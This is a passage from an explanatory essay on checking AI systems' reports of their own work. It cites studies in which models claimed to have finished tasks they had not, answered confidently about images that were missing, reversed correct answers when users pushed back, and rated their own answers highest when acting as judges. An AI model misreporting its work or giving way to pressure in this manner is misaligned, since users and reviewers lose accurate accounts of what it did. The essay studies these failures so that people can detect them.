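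These scores are weak evidence about honest reporting in real work. The test has fewer than three prompts for each part of the document, mostly simple, everyday requests. It also leaves out agentic work, in which a model takes actions such as running programs and then reports what it did. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, and got the highest score. It may have deserved that score, but models often give their own answers higher scores when they act as judges. Guo and Wolfe had people check the rubrics against sample responses, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They also warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously.

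In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported deception in 4.8% of responses from its o3 model and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 with reasoning, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Deception here includes claiming to have completed a task that the model had not completed. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both models are now old, and the company was measuring its own products, but the results show that a model that rarely makes false claims in ordinary conversations may make them often when something it needs is missing.

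A true report can also mislead a user who doesn't know what the check covered. The agents in the video-editing study mostly checked technical matters, so the documentary maker could learn little about whether the scene worked from a truthful "I checked the video."

A reviewer should rely on the software's own records where she can. A log can show that the system opened a transcript at 10:42 and compared 31 quotations with it. If she asks the model whether it made the comparison, she gets another generated answer. OpenAI wants models to offer a more detailed audit trail on request, but a trail the model writes from memory is weaker evidence than one the software records automatically.

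The system's reasons are harder to confirm than its actions. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that produces its answer, but a log can't show whether it does. The documentary maker can still test a stated reason. If the system gives "this cut keeps the retraction" as its reason for ranking a cut first, she can remove the retraction and ask again. If the ranking stays the same, that would suggest the retraction mattered less than the stated reason implied.

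### When the user pushes back

A ranking is of little use if the system abandons it as soon as the user objects. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. But the challenges to wrong answers pointed towards the right one, and users who don't know the right answer can't count on pushing in that direction.

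Both companies want their models to resist this kind of pressure. OpenAI says a model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user, and the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and considers it dishonest to placate people with deliberately vague answers. Answering "both objections have their strengths" would be dishonest in this way if the system still rated one as clearly better.

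The philosopher might challenge a verdict on purpose to see whether the system keeps it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of its verdicts are right, and that when she merely says she disagrees, it keeps 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The chance that a verdict is right then rises only to about 79% if the system keeps it, and falls to about 23% if the system drops it. If the system kept every verdict, this test would not help her tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

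She will learn more if she gives a reason. If she points out that an objection attacks a claim she never made, the system should recheck her text and change its ranking if she is right. Similarly, if the documentary maker explains that an aeroplane was passing during the engineer's silence, the system should reconsider any cut it favoured because the silence seemed to show reluctance.
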